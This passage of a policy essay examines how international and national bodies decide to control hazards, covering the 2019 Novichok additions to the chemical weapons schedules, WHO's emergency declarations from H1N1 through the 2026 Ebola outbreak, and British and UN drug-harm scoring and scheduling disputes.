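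The breadth was also sensible under the decision rule in the first section. The Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks, so listing a harmless relative has almost no downside, and even a low probability of danger justifies listing a chemical. A list of seven chemicals would have been as easy to evade as the drug schedules were for designer-drug makers.

The other three Russian groups went beyond the joint proposal:

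- The third was a single further Novichok that Mirzayanov had described.
- The fourth consisted of two families of carbamates, which affect the same enzyme as Novichoks but have a different chemistry. The United States had studied them as weapons during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons.
- The fifth was a set of 14 chemicals that some Western reference books had identified as Novichoks.

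The OPCW's technical staff concluded that the fifth group did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. These chemicals were also unlikely to have been the Salisbury agent, because chemists expected them to break down readily in water, whereas that agent had persisted.

A Canadian diplomat told Sanders-Zakre (2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*) that Russia had submitted the five groups as a package and refused to remove the fifth. The Council therefore rejected all five, although it saw no obstacle to listing the first four.

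### The bargain

In April 2019 Russia suggested merging the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. By September Russia had accepted that the fifth group would not win enough support, and it dropped the group.

The Conference then took both decisions with one fall of the gavel. No delegation asked to speak, and the formal proceedings lasted a few seconds before applause broke out, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

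The United States and its partners got both of the chemical families they proposed listed in full, including the one that reportedly included the Salisbury agent. Russia got chemicals from an American research programme added to the strictest schedule. The guidelines limited the bargaining, since the one group that failed the technical evaluation stayed off the list. The bargain also made the list broader than the joint proposal alone would have.

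Russia may have had another reason to welcome a delay, because states did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the first Novichoks were made. The timing suggests a motive but does not prove that this was why Russia objected.

### What the amendment left out

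The main Novichok families combine one of two chemical cores with one of two side branches. The 2019 decisions covered them unevenly:

| | Amidine branch | Guanidine branch |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphonate core | Whole family | One chemical |
| Phosphate core | Whole family | Nothing |

In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing both guanidine families in full. That August, less than three months after the amendment took effect, Navalny survived a poisoning in Russia. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was not on any schedule and combined features of the phosphate entry and the single guanidine chemical. Alvira (2022) explains in *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control* that the agent was apparently from the guanidine group.

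Costanzi and Koblentz identified other gaps. Many known carbamate nerve agents fall outside the two listed families, and the amendment added none of the precursors used to make the agents it listed. The Australia Group, whose 42 members coordinate export controls on such chemicals, added some precursors to its own list. Costanzi and Koblentz want both bodies to list precursors by family instead of one at a time.

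Listing by family makes a schedule harder to use. A customs officer who reads a chemical's name on a shipping form may not be able to tell whether it belongs to a family of 300 billion molecules. Costanzi and Koblentz propose software that would let people without chemical training check. The OPCW also publishes a handbook of individual chemicals. The 2024 edition includes 84 from the new Schedule 1 entries, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC).

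No government appears to have formally proposed another change to the schedules since 2019. In October 2022, Koblentz and Costanzi still called the steps taken "important, but incomplete" in an article introduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichok Nerve Agents after the Skripal and Navalny Incidents* (2022).

Kelle doubts that longer lists can solve the problem, because no list will ever be complete. He recommends that governments reaffirm the general-purpose criterion and make clear that it covers assassinations as well as wars. Reaffirming it would take little effort, but it would not replace a listing. Once an agent is in Schedule 1, making it in quantity at an undeclared site breaks the rules, and inspectors do not have to prove what the maker intended.

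The OPCW can meanwhile prepare inspectors for unlisted agents without an amendment. It keeps a database of chemical measurements that laboratories use to identify samples. In a November 2025 note, the OPCW reported that its experts had recommended adding data on unscheduled chemicals relevant to the Convention. An entry helps a laboratory recognise an agent but does not oblige any state to declare that it has one.

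## 2005 to 2026: when the WHO declares a health emergency

Before 2005, the International Health Regulations, the treaty that WHO members use to limit the spread of disease, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new lung disease that spread around the world in 2003, was not on that list. In 2005 the members adopted a general definition of a health emergency that covers diseases nobody has seen before, much as the general-purpose criterion covers unlisted chemical weapons. The new Regulations took effect in 2007 and bind almost every country.

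### The definition, element by element

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event with two further features. It must pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and it must potentially require a coordinated international response. Each element leaves a lot to judgement:

- Extraordinary event. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary". An event can be an outbreak or anything else that creates a potential for disease, and the origin of the disease does not matter. A chemical leak could therefore qualify.
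- Risk to other states. A public health risk is a "likelihood" of an event that may harm people's health. The disease need not have crossed a border yet. This is a test of risk and not only of hazard, but the Regulations do not fix how likely the spread must be.
- Coordinated response. The word "potentially" sets a low bar, because almost any serious outbreak near a border might need help from abroad.

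The WHO does not require a minimum number of cases or deaths to declare an emergency. A fixed number would be easier to apply, but it would suit some diseases badly, because ten thousand cases of seasonal flu would be normal and just ten of smallpox would be a disaster.

### From a first report to a decision

1. Notification. When a government detects an unusual outbreak, its officials answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a substantial risk of international spread? Is there a substantial risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and human cases of a new type of influenza.
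2. Verification. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists. It must ask the government concerned to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
3. Consultation. If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, the next step is to consult the affected government.
4. Advice. The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts.
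5. Decision. The Director-General decides whether the event is a PHEIC.

The notification test is easier to meet than the definition of an emergency. Governments must notify the WHO of a serious and unexpected outbreak even if it is unlikely to spread abroad. The fourth question is awkward for governments because it makes the risk that other countries may overreact a reason to report an outbreak, and reporting it makes overreaction more likely.

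The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, when the PHEIC should end, and which temporary recommendations to issue (WHO, 2023). The Director-General does not have to follow this advice.

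The Director-General has more power than anyone in the drug, export-control or chemical weapons systems, because no assembly votes on the declaration and no government can veto it. The Director-General must consider information from the affected state, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic. An adviser who worries about border closures may therefore still be within the criteria.

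The main legal consequence of declaring an emergency is a set of non-binding temporary recommendations. The Director-General can renew them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly is the annual meeting of WHO's members and is normally held in May, so the recommendations can last at most between about one and two years, depending on the date of the declaration.

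A PHEIC itself has no expiry date and continues until the Director-General ends it, whereas an emergency listing of a drug in the United States lapses if officials do nothing. WHO declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, and the committee was still meeting about it in 2023. WHO kept issuing temporary recommendations on polio for years, which is hard to reconcile with the two-Assembly limit on them.

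### H1N1 influenza in 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009. The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 25 April, and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a PHEIC the same day. The committee admitted in its 217-word statement that important information was missing.

The later controversy was mostly about a separate WHO scale of pandemic phases. On 11 June Chan raised the alert level to phase 6, the highest. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Most H1N1 patients recovered without treatment, but some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, so the announcement was worth a lot of money to those companies.

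WHO kept the names of the committee's members secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure. In June 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *British Medical Journal* that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for makers of influenza drugs. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO's secrecy the same month. WHO published the names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.

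In 2011, a review committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of malfeasance and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It also criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret and for lacking a consistent way to measure a pandemic's severity.

The critics' evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. They showed that some advisers had financial ties and that companies profited, but not that the ties changed a decision. The review could not fully settle the matter either, because influence over a confidential meeting rarely leaves direct evidence and because the Director-General appoints review committees. WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the advisers' names and interests at the start.

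The dispute led WHO to separate countries' own pandemic plans from the global phases. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) describes this as an example of "rollback", where states respond to an unpopular use of emergency power by reducing that power.

### Ebola in West Africa in 2014

After being accused of overreacting to H1N1 influenza in 2009, WHO was criticized for responding too slowly to Ebola in 2014. Guinea reported an outbreak in March, and the disease had reached Liberia by the end of that month. Director-General Margaret Chan declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

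The committee gave international spread as a reason for the declaration, but Ebola had already been spreading between countries for four months. The committee did not cause the delay, because Chan, the Director-General, did not convene it until August. A Director-General who doubts that an emergency exists, or fears the consequences of declaring one, can choose not to ask for the committee's advice.

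In 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO emails and documents about the delay, which showed that officials had worried a declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. In July 2015 an independent panel commissioned by WHO concluded that the delay was unjustifiable. The Regulations allow WHO to consider economic damage but not whether a declaration would offend a government, so this case is closer to political capture than the H1N1 case was.

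### Ebola in Congo, 2018 to 2019

The DRC declared an Ebola outbreak in its eastern provinces on 1 August 2018. The committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting the disease had reached Uganda. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a 2025 analysis of the committees' statements, quotes the members as accepting that the Ugandan cases "constitute international spread of disease". They also called the outbreak extraordinary, but advised against a PHEIC because they judged that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, told reporters that there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose.

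In *To declare or not to declare* (2019), David Fidler, an American scholar of global health law, criticised the refusals, arguing that the outbreak already met the legal definition and that the committee was therefore refusing for reasons outside it. The definition depends on whether an event may require a coordinated response, not on whether a declaration would improve that response.

Fidler is right about the definition, but the committee had a practical reason for caution. A PHEIC brings no automatic money, and it can lead airlines and neighbouring governments to cut off the places that need supplies and staff. Under the Regulations, the Director-General must also consider interference with traffic. If governments often respond to a declaration with travel bans, an adviser who cares about the patients may reasonably hesitate to recommend one. But the declaration then depends on a private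 forecast of how governments will behave, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was based on the disease or the forecast.

On 17 July 2019 the committee changed its advice, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, declared a PHEIC. More than 1,600 people had died. The main stated reason was a first case in Goma, a city of about two million that the members called a gateway to the rest of the country and the world. That case clearly raised the risk, but it was inside the DRC, unlike the earlier cases in Uganda. The members also wanted the world to pay more attention, which is not part of the definition of a PHEIC.

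### Eight days in January 2020

The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020. China had confirmed 557 cases, several other countries had found cases in travellers, and the committee accepted that the virus was passing between people. The members divided almost evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Those against thought it was too early, given the small number of cases abroad. The committee also complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice.

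The committee met again a week later and agreed that there was an emergency, and Tedros declared one on 30 January. By then WHO knew of 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them in 18 countries outside China. Some of the increase in confirmed cases came from wider testing, so the virus was spreading more slowly than the count was rising.

Delay matters more when a disease spreads faster. If cases double every three days, they multiply by about six in eight days (2^(8/3) ≈ 6.3), but if they double every three weeks, they grow by only about 30% in that time. A body facing a fast disease should therefore accept weaker evidence, because many more people can be infected during the full review in the first section's decision rule. In January 2020 nobody knew the doubling time exactly, but the committee had enough evidence of rapid growth to justify an alarm.

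The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January. But it described February 2020 as a lost month because many governments did little after the declaration. According to the 2021 WHO review that Zhang and Guo cite, most governments didn't substantially step up their response until Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, although that word then had no legal meaning under the Regulations. The slow response in the six weeks between the declaration and 11 March probably did more harm than the committee's eight-day delay.

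### Mpox and the overruled majority

In 2022 mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, spread through many countries with no previous outbreaks. WHO knew of 3,040 cases in 47 countries when the committee first met on 23 June. Most of the patients were men who have sex with men, and few became severely ill. The committee advised against declaring a PHEIC, although some members disagreed.

When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway on 23 July, after WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries. It was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration.

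Opponents of the declaration cited the disease's low severity and the risk of stigma. Supporters cited its rapid spread into new countries and the chance to stop it before it settled there. They disagreed partly about the facts and partly about whether a mild disease can be "extraordinary". The definition does not mention severity, so Tedros had a good legal case. The rules also allowed him to overrule the majority, since they ask the committee only for its views.

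The power to declare an emergency over the objections of nine experts could also let a Director-General refuse to declare one that experts support, perhaps after pressure from a government. The best protection is publicity, but nothing in the Regulations clearly requires a Director-General to disclose how the experts voted. Outsiders know about this split only because Tedros announced it.

It is unclear how much the declaration achieved. Cases fell in the following months as people changed their behaviour and some received vaccines. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. Zhang and Guo point out that the declaration did not bring fair access to vaccines worldwide. WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, this time with the committee's support.

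### Two studies of the committees' statements

The committee publishes a statement after each meeting. Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020) read 66 of them, covering nine events from H1N1 to the early weeks of COVID-19, to see which parts of the definition the committees used. The WHO declared six of the nine events emergencies. Mullen and colleagues found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an event had met.

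*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extends the work to 101 statements, issued between April 2009 and November 2023 by ten committees. Seven of the ten dealt with events that became emergencies. One researcher read and coded each statement by hand, without a preset list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes. The study again found that committees applied the criteria inconsistently. Similar facts led to different results:

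| Fact before the committee | Emergency declared | No emergency declared |
|---|---|---|
| The disease had crossed a border | Ebola in West Africa, August 2014 | Ebola in Congo, June 2019 |
| People were infecting each other | COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | COVID-19, 23 January 2020 |
| Sustained spread between people was not yet established | H1N1, April 2009 | MERS, 2013 to 2015 |

Committees disagreed about how to treat uncertainty. In 2016 the Zika committee gave "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason for declaring an emergency, while members of the first COVID-19 committee wanted to wait for more information.

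Some of these differences are easier to defend than the study suggests. A fact can count in favour of an emergency without being enough for one, and H1N1 influenza was likely to spread much more easily than MERS. No single fact settles a case in the table, as one would expect when a definition has several elements. The better evidence of inconsistency is that committees gave reasons that were not in the definition. The Ebola committee did so in 2019, and in January 2023 the COVID-19 committee wanted to keep the emergency partly to "maintain global attention".

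The statements have improved. They averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and they now regularly mention conflicts of interest. The mpox committee was the first to go through all three criteria clearly when it considered a declaration, but it did not go through them again when it advised ending that emergency.

### What a public statement can show

A committee's statement is good evidence of how it justified its advice. Failing to explain in the statement how the event met the definition is a failure even if the decision was right, because governments and the public then have no explanation to check, whatever the members discussed.

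A committee's statement is much weaker evidence of why its members reached their view. The meetings are confidential. A short statement may leave out a careful discussion of all three criteria, and a long one may have been easier to write once the decision had been made. The threefold increase in length shows that WHO now explains more, but its committees may not be thinking more carefully.

The Ebola emails of 2014 show how much published statements can leave out. Officials discussed their worry about angering governments before any committee met, so studies that count those statements could not have detected it. These studies also miss events for which no Director-General called a meeting. A better record would include the vote, a short account of the minority's reasons, and a note on each criterion. WHO could publish these without naming who said what, so members could still speak freely.

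### The dispute over a yes-or-no alarm

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has no lower level of alert. Critics have wanted one since 2015, when the panel on the West African Ebola epidemic proposed an intermediate alert. A WHO review committee supported the idea in 2016, but WHO left it out of its later plans. The split over COVID-19 revived the idea, and some governments proposed a traffic-light system with green, amber and red levels.

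The argument for graded alerts is that a yes-or-no choice prevents a committee from conveying all it knows. In January 2020 about half the members were ready to recommend declaring an emergency, but governments received the answer "no". With an amber alert, the committee could have told them that the danger was serious and the evidence incomplete. An amber alert would also have fitted the decision rule in the first section, which justifies a milder step at a lower probability of danger.

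Clare Wenham and colleagues objected to the traffic-light idea in *The Lancet* in 2021. They argued that the problem was how WHO and governments used the existing alarm, which more levels would not fix. Each new level would need its own criteria and give governments another decision to dispute. Governments might also treat an amber alert as permission to wait for a red one before acting.

Zhang and Guo add that WHO already gives graded information. It sends governments continuous updates through a restricted website and publishes reports on outbreaks that are not emergencies. They also doubt that a lower-level alert would raise money, since even a PHEIC often fails to. They reject a regional alert because WHO's regions are administrative and a disease may spread from one to another.

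The argument about money is strong, but it does not answer the complaint about hidden information. Technical updates reach specialists rather than the presidents and finance ministers whom a formal alert would reach. The disagreement is therefore about how a divided committee would use an amber level. It might issue a useful warning a week earlier, or it might settle on amber as a compromise and delay declaring an emergency. The COVID-19 committee waited only eight days, and it might have waited longer with an amber alert already in place. Nobody can test this on past outbreaks, because committee members never had an amber option.

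### The "pandemic emergency" level

WHO's members negotiated changes to the Regulations for 21 months, starting from more than 300 proposals. A draft contained an "early action alert" for events below the PHEIC threshold. Negotiators reduced it to "enhanced action advice" and then dropped it. On 1 June 2024 the members instead adopted a level above the PHEIC. WHO's office for the Americas, PAHO (2024), described the new level as "a higher level of alarm".

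The change took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States had rejected it that July, so it does not bind the US government. Under the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), a pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
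- It exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

All four criteria must be met, which makes the level hard to reach. But a high risk of meeting the first three is enough, so the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. COVID-19 could arguably have qualified by the end of January 2020, when Wuhan's hospitals were already overwhelmed and the virus had reached 18 other countries.

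The WHO Director-General still decides whether to declare an emergency, with advice from the Emergency Committee. Other amendments require WHO to work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and tests. If a government refuses help with a serious outbreak, WHO "should" now share the information it has with other states. The previous wording was "may".

Critics said the new level changed nothing. That is nearly true under the Regulations themselves, because the duties on access to medical products apply to every PHEIC, not only to a pandemic emergency. Zhang and Guo think the critics underestimate the new level. They argue that it gives legal form to a power Tedros had already used in March 2020. They also expect it to trigger parts of the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025, once that treaty is in force. These parts include rules on sharing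 vaccines, technology and virus samples.

The reform also created a graded system by placing the pandemic emergency above the PHEIC, which used to be the highest formal alarm. This helps governments tell a regional danger from a global one. But governments far from an outbreak could also learn to ignore anything short of a pandemic emergency, which is the effect Wenham and colleagues feared from an amber level.

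### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

The new rules had their first major test in 2026. WHO reported that the DRC declared an outbreak on 15 May after laboratories found Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in eight samples. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day. Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May, two days after the laboratory results. In the previous large outbreak in the same region, WHO took almost a year to declare one.

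Tedros declared the emergency before convening a committee, which no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The Regulations allow this if the affected governments agree that an emergency exists, and the Director-General then asks the committee which recommendations to make. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the committee has to give its view first. In this case, both health ministers had been consulted and neither government objected. Governments that are open about an outbreak can therefore get a faster declaration, but the Director-General cannot use this route when a government denies that there is an outbreak.

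The evidence was thin but alarming. In the declaration, WHO went through the definition element by element:

- Extraordinary event. The DRC had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that many more cases were undetected. At least four health workers had died, fighting made the area hard to reach, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed.
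- Risk to other states. Two travellers from the DRC had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link between them.
- Coordinated response. Health workers needed international help to find out how large the outbreak was and to bring it under control.

WHO rightly treated the uncertainty about the number of cases as a reason to act, as the Zika committee had done in 2016. A high share of positive samples from scattered places makes a large hidden outbreak more likely, and waiting for exact numbers would have given the virus more time to spread. On the day of the declaration, WHO corrected its earlier report of a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa because a confirmatory test was negative, but the argument for an emergency did not depend on that case.

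The declaration also stated that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, without discussing the four conditions for one. The conclusion was reasonable, because WHO judged the global risk to be low. But the pandemic emergency level is new, and a short explanation would have shown governments how WHO interprets the conditions.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed on both points. Tedros had already announced the decision publicly, so disagreeing would have been awkward. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the chair, Lucille Blumberg, described the committee's "prime aim" as supporting the decision and deciding whether there was an emergency. These are different tasks, and asking experts to review a decision already made saves time but makes their advice less independent. The shortcut is best kept for cases as urgent and clear as this one.

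The emergency declaration had no levels, but the recommendations that followed were graded by risk. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for other countries. WHO advised the two affected countries to screen departing travellers and follow each patient's contacts for 21 days. It advised their neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams, and distant countries mainly to inform travellers and watch for cases. It advised every country against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected states.

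Governments could ignore this advice, and the United States barred citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entering. WHO had warned that such bans push people towards unmonitored border crossings and delay help. Bans also punish the countries that reported the outbreak, which may make the next country with an outbreak slower to report it.

WHO declared the emergency quickly, but this could not make up for slow detection. WHO staff thought that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. The usual tests in the region were designed for a different Ebola virus and missed this one, and samples had to travel about 1,700 kilometres to a suitable laboratory in Kinshasa. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, accused WHO of being "a little late". Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own surveillance and does not replace it. He was right that the Regulations leave detection to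 governments, but this also means that how quickly WHO can act depends on the weakest laboratory involved.

When the committee met again on 18 August, Uganda had quickly controlled its outbreak and had found no new cases since 16 July, but the epidemic in the DRC was still growing fast. Tedros kept the PHEIC in place and again decided that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The next recommendations came on 24 August, two days after the first were due to expire. The gap probably mattered little, since the advice was not binding.

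The committee met for a third time on 17 November, and Tedros extended the emergency the next day. By then the disease had reached 68 health zones in eight Congolese provinces, and Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases. WHO found that 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the DRC in the previous three weeks had occurred outside treatment centres, which meant that health workers were still reaching many patients too late or not at all. On 27 November WHO (2026) called for better security and faster research in updated recommendations.

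## 2007 to 2026: harm scores, overruled advisers and the marijuana case

WHO can declare a health emergency within days, but drug officials often spend years on substances that people have used for centuries. The drug laws of 1961 to 1971 listed factors to consider but did not weight them, so each decision depended on how officials privately balanced one kind of harm against another. In 2007 a group of British researchers proposed a numerical score instead.

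### Scoring drug harm in Britain

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts drugs in Class A, B or C, and the class sets the maximum sentence. Possession carries up to seven years in prison for Class A, five for Class B and two for Class C. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a panel of outside experts, before changing a drug's class, but they do not have to follow its advice.

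David Nutt, a psychiatrist and drug researcher, published the first score in *The Lancet* in March 2007 with Leslie King, William Saulsbury and Colin Blakemore. They chose nine kinds of harm:

- Physical harm: immediate damage, long-term damage and the dangers of injecting.
- Dependence: the intensity of the pleasure, psychological dependence and physical dependence.
- Social harm: the effects of intoxication, other damage to society and the cost of health care.

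Two groups of experts rated each drug from 0 to 3 on each harm, and the average was the drug's score. One group was made up of the 29 addiction psychiatrists who replied, out of 77 invited. The other included chemists, pharmacologists, forensic scientists and police officers, who met to discuss their ratings and could revise them. The two groups broadly agreed.

Counting the nine harms equally was itself a judgement about values. In 2010 Nutt, King and the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips published a second study that set the weights openly. At a one-day workshop, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a group Nutt had founded that year, assessed 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users and seven harm to others, such as injury, crime and damage to families.

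1. On each criterion, the panel gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the others in proportion, with 0 meaning no harm.
2. The panel compared the criteria by asking how much the gap between 0 and 100 on one mattered beside the same gap on another. The answers became weights that added up to 100%.
3. The researchers multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. A score of 50 on a criterion with a 10% weight therefore added 5 points to a drug's total.

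| Drug | 2007 score (out of 3) | 2007 rank | 2010 score (out of 100) | 2010 rank | Class in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 1.85 | 5th | 72 | 1st | None |
| Heroin | 2.77 | 1st | 55 | 2nd | A |
| Cannabis | 1.33 | 11th | 20 | 8th | B |
| Ecstasy | 1.09 | 18th | 9 | 17th | A |

Alcohol ranked first in 2010 because of its harm to other people, which accounted for 46 of its 72 points. Heroin scored higher than alcohol for harm to users (34 points to 26) but much lower for harm to others (21 points).

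The panel gave harm to users about 46% of the total weight. Crack cocaine scored 37 points for harm to users and 17 for harm to others, so it would have overtaken alcohol only if harm to users had carried about 70% of the weight. Someone could therefore disagree substantially with the panel's weighting and still rank alcohol first.

### Objections to the scores

Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson attacked the whole approach in the journal *Addiction* in 2011. They objected, among other things, that a single ranking mixes the danger to each user with the harm to the whole country. Suppose one drug kills 1 in 100 of its 1,000 users and another kills 1 in 10,000 of its 10 million users. The first is a hundred times as dangerous to take, but it causes only 10 deaths while the second causes 1,000. US officials faced the same problem when they compared emergency visits for marijuana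 and heroin.

They also objected that a drug's harm depends partly on its legal status. Alcohol does a lot of damage partly because shops sell it everywhere, and heroin users catch infections partly because they inject in secret with shared needles. A score measures harm under the present law and does not predict what would happen under a different one.

Other critics pointed to the small panel, whose members had largely chosen themselves. In a 2015 study, 40 experts from across the EU used the same 16 criteria and reached a very similar ranking, which answered some of this criticism. The study was not fully independent, because Nutt and Phillips were among its researchers. A larger panel can also share the same mistaken assumptions.

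Nutt replied that an imperfect score was better than none. British law already ranks drugs by class, so ministers make these comparisons without showing how. Anyone who disagrees with the panel's weights can change them and see how the scores change, which nobody can do with a minister's unexplained judgement.

The reply is a good defence of scoring as a way to expose inconsistencies. Ecstasy's place in Class A, for example, is hard to explain when experts repeatedly ranked it near the bottom for harm. But the reply does not address the point about legal status, which matters most for choosing controls. Under the decision rule in the first section, a control is worth imposing for the harm it prevents, and alcohol's score of 72 does not measure how much harm a ban would prevent.

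### Nutt's dismissal

Nutt became chair of the Advisory Council in 2008. The council had advised keeping cannabis in Class C, but the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved the drug to Class B in January 2009. The following month the council advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and the government refused.

Nutt had also annoyed Smith with an article that compared ecstasy with horse riding. Nutt estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. Smith asked for an apology. That July, Nutt gave a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. A research centre published the lecture as a pamphlet in October.

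Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009. Johnson said Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

Ministers had the right to overrule the council on cannabis. Smith cited stronger strains and uncertainty about their long-term effects, and a minister may reasonably be more cautious than a scientist. Johnson's dismissal of Nutt is harder to defend. The council's members were unpaid academics whose work was to study drugs and discuss them in public, and an adviser who risks dismissal for repeating unwelcome findings has a reason to soften them. Johnson had some grounds, because Nutt had criticised the policy as well as describing the science. But the policy was about how harmful the drugs were, so Nutt could hardly discuss the science without discussing the policy.

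After protests from senior scientists, the government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. Under these rules:

- advisers may publish and discuss their research, and may speak to the media;
- advisers should make clear in what capacity they are speaking;
- advisers should respect the government's right to decide on wider grounds than science;
- ministers should not prejudge the advice, and should explain publicly why they reject it;
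- neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

The last rule was the most disputed, since a minister could claim that almost any public criticism undermined trust. The Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers, has referred to the principles since May 2010. The principles give an adviser's freedom to speak more protection than the previous arrangements did, but they are not a statute, and ministers still appoint the advisers.

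In 2011 Parliament also removed a requirement that the council include people from particular fields, such as medicine and chemistry. The same law introduced a British form of emergency listing, which lasts up to a year.

### The UN vote on cannabis in 2020

The governments that wrote the 1961 treaty put cannabis in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, the strictest list. WHO's drug experts did not carry out a full critical review of it until 2018. They concluded that cannabis did not belong in Schedule IV with drugs like the most potent fentanyl variants, because it was less dangerous and had shown some medical promise.

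They still wanted to keep cannabis in Schedule I. They did not consider it as risky as most other drugs in that schedule, but noted how many people it harmed worldwide. The number of users had counted against marijuana in the US reviews too.

WHO sent its recommendations to the UN in January 2019. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed its decision twice and voted on 2 December 2020:

| Recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
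|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Move dronabinol (a form of THC) from the 1971 treaty to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Delete "extracts and tinctures" of cannabis as a separate entry | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt preparations that are mainly cannabidiol (CBD) and have no more than 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

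The Commission did not vote on the remaining recommendations, because they depended on moving dronabinol. If one supporter had voted against the first proposal, it would have failed in a 26 to 26 tie. Under the 1971 treaty's two-thirds rule, it would have needed 36 votes.

The United States, India and most European members voted to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, while China, Russia, Brazil and Japan voted against. Opponents worried that people would take the change as a sign that cannabis was safe. The vote had little legal effect because cannabis stayed in Schedule I. Governments still had to limit it to medical and scientific purposes, and each could keep stricter laws.

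The rejected proposals show that delegates did not simply divide into supporters and opponents of WHO. Cannabidiol is not intoxicating, and WHO had already advised against controlling it. But several governments doubted that WHO had enough evidence for the 0.2% limit, and some thought an exemption should not be created through a footnote to a schedule. The two-year review produced a sound recommendation on cannabis but a badly designed one on cannabidiol.

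### Listing fentanyl's relatives as a class

The US government faced a different problem with fentanyl, an opioid that doctors use for severe pain. In the 2010s, chemists made many unlisted variants of it, and some killed people before the DEA could list them. On 6 February 2018, the DEA listed the whole family on an emergency basis.

A fentanyl molecule has a central ring with a tail on one side and, on the other, a second ring and a short side chain. The order covered any unlisted chemical that differed from fentanyl in one or more of five ways:

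- a different single ring at the end of the tail;
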